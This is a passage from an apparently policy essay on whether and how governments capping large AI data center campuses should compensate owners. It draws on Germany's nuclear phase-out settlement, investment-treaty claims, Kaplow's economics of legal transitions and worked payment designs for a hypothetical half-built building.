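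The court also faulted the closing dates, which would prevent two companies from using up their 2002 allowances. It protected those allowances more strongly than the 2010 ones because they had been part of the original bargain for giving up nuclear power.

In 2020 the court found Parliament's first attempt at compensation inadequate. The companies and the government then settled for about €2.43 billion. Only €142.5 million of this was for devalued investments, according to the Bundesumweltministerium's summary of the terms, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. The other €2.285 billion was for electricity that the companies could no longer produce. Repaying what builders spent during a short period of reliance therefore cost much less than compensating them for lost output.

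A company would have the best claim by analogy if a government had urged it to build a gigawatt campus and capped the site a few months later. The claim would be weaker if the company had relied only on the absence of a limit, because the German constitution generally doesn't protect businesses against changes in economic regulation.

The court allowed legislatures to use transitional periods instead of cash. The judges noted that Germany could have avoided part of the loss by staggering the closures differently, without moving the final date. A cap could similarly let C run for a few years and then close it. This would cost taxpayers less, but C would be computing in the meantime.

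### Foreign owners and other governments

Vattenfall, one of the German companies, belongs to the Swedish state. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it also took Germany to international arbitration and agreed to drop that case as part of the settlement. Investment treaties can give foreign owners this second route to compensation, which domestic companies lack.

Such claims could arise over American data centers too. K&L Gates advises foreign investors to arrange their holdings so that a treaty covers them, ideally before they invest and in any case before a dispute is reasonably foreseeable. The firm thinks some treaties may offer stronger protection than domestic law. Two companies with identical half-built halls might therefore receive different payments if only one has a foreign parent. Governments negotiating a cap could agree to bar investment claims against one another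 over it, but they would still have to honor their treaties with countries that stayed out.

Governments will also want compensation. In 1921 Hughes asked each navy to absorb the cost of its own abandoned ships, which was easier to accept because all three were giving some up. A country with many more unfinished campuses than its rivals may ask for more. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and they suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage them to join. Guaranteed time on inspected machines abroad could replace some of the computing a country gave up, but it wouldn't repay the banks that financed the unfinished campuses.

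### Does compensation encourage overbuilding?

Full compensation could add to a rush to build. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that the risk of a new law is much like any other business risk, and that investors should normally carry it themselves. In *Transition Policy* (2003), he compares government compensation to flood relief, which leads people to build too much on land that floods. If companies expect to lose money when the government bans a harmful product, they make less of it beforehand, which is what the government would want.

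Suppose a company can start C's shell now or wait a year. Starting now earns an extra $50 million if no cap comes and loses $250 million if one does. With a 25 percent chance of a cap, the expected gain is $37.5 million and the expected loss $62.5 million, so the company waits. It would start now if the government promised to repay the whole loss, or even half of it, since repaying half would cut the expected loss to about $31 million.

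This seems to contradict Dana's view that the prospect of payment would slow a race to develop, but Dana was writing about owners who could expect payment for land they had left undeveloped. A company that can claim only its construction costs has to build something before it can claim anything.

Kaplow's argument is weaker if companies can't insure against a cap. The legal scholars Masur and Nash (2010) conclude that private insurers will be unable to price the risk of legal change, so relief must come from government. *Compensation for Takings*, an economic analysis, similarly argues for compensation as a form of insurance. Kaplow replies that large companies with many shareholders have little need for insurance. This is convincing for Meta or Amazon, but less so for a developer whose only asset is one campus.

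Lenders would charge borrowers more interest to cover the risk. If a bank saw a 10 percent chance each year that a cap would stop an energized hall, and expected to recover 70 percent of a $2.5 billion loan if it did, it would want about three percentage points more interest, or $75 million a year. The extra interest is a useful deterrent to oversized sites, but it becomes a problem if lenders expect the cap to tighten later and charge owners of smaller sites more as well.

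Kaplow's main result also assumes that the government regulates well. If the cap turned out to be a mistake, the data centers that companies never built for fear of it would be a loss. People who doubt that large sites are dangerous therefore have a reason to favor compensation, one that supporters of the cap do not share.

If the government refuses to compensate owners, those who stand to lose hundreds of millions of dollars will fight the cap in court and in the legislature. Covering all of their unrecovered spending would cost $1 billion for each gigawatt stopped at the shell stage and $3 billion for each gigawatt of energized halls. Paying for lost profits could add another $4 billion per gigawatt. A government facing that bill might set the cap too high to have much effect.

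### Paying for building C

Suppose the owner of C had spent $200 million of the shell's $500 million cost when the government announced the cap, and that the shell is worth $250 million for another use. The table leaves out chips and utility collateral.

| Design | Government pays | Owner's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Nothing | $250 million |
| Unrecovered spending from before the announcement | $100 million | $150 million |
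| All unrecovered spending | $250 million | None |
| Purchase at cost | $500 million for a building worth $250 million | None |
| Lost market value | Up to $1.25 billion | None, and it gets the expected profit |

Repaying only what the owner spent before the announcement looks like the best of these options. It resembles the German court's treatment of investments, and it leaves the owner with the risk of any later work. A company could still start building early in the hope of being repaid, so the government should cover only part of the loss. It should also base the payment on the work in place on the day of the announcement, not on invoices, or owners will pay their contractors in advance.

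Buying C has a different advantage because a public owner could use the building for ordinary servers instead of waiting for a repeal. But a government that wanted more AI computing could also keep the shell ready for AI chips, so other parties to a treaty would still want safeguards against a restart.

The money could come from owners whose buildings are exempt. Kaplow points out that an exemption can leave its holder better off than before the law, because it keeps new competitors out. When the activity is harmful, he prefers cash to an exemption that gives the same relief, because a company that takes the cash stops. If C were exempt, its owner could make up to $1 billion in extra profit by finishing it. A charge of $1 million per exempt megawatt would raise $250 million from C, enough to cover the unrecovered spending on a stopped shell of the same size. Under a strict stop rule there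 would be few exempt owners to charge, so taxpayers would fund most of any repayment.
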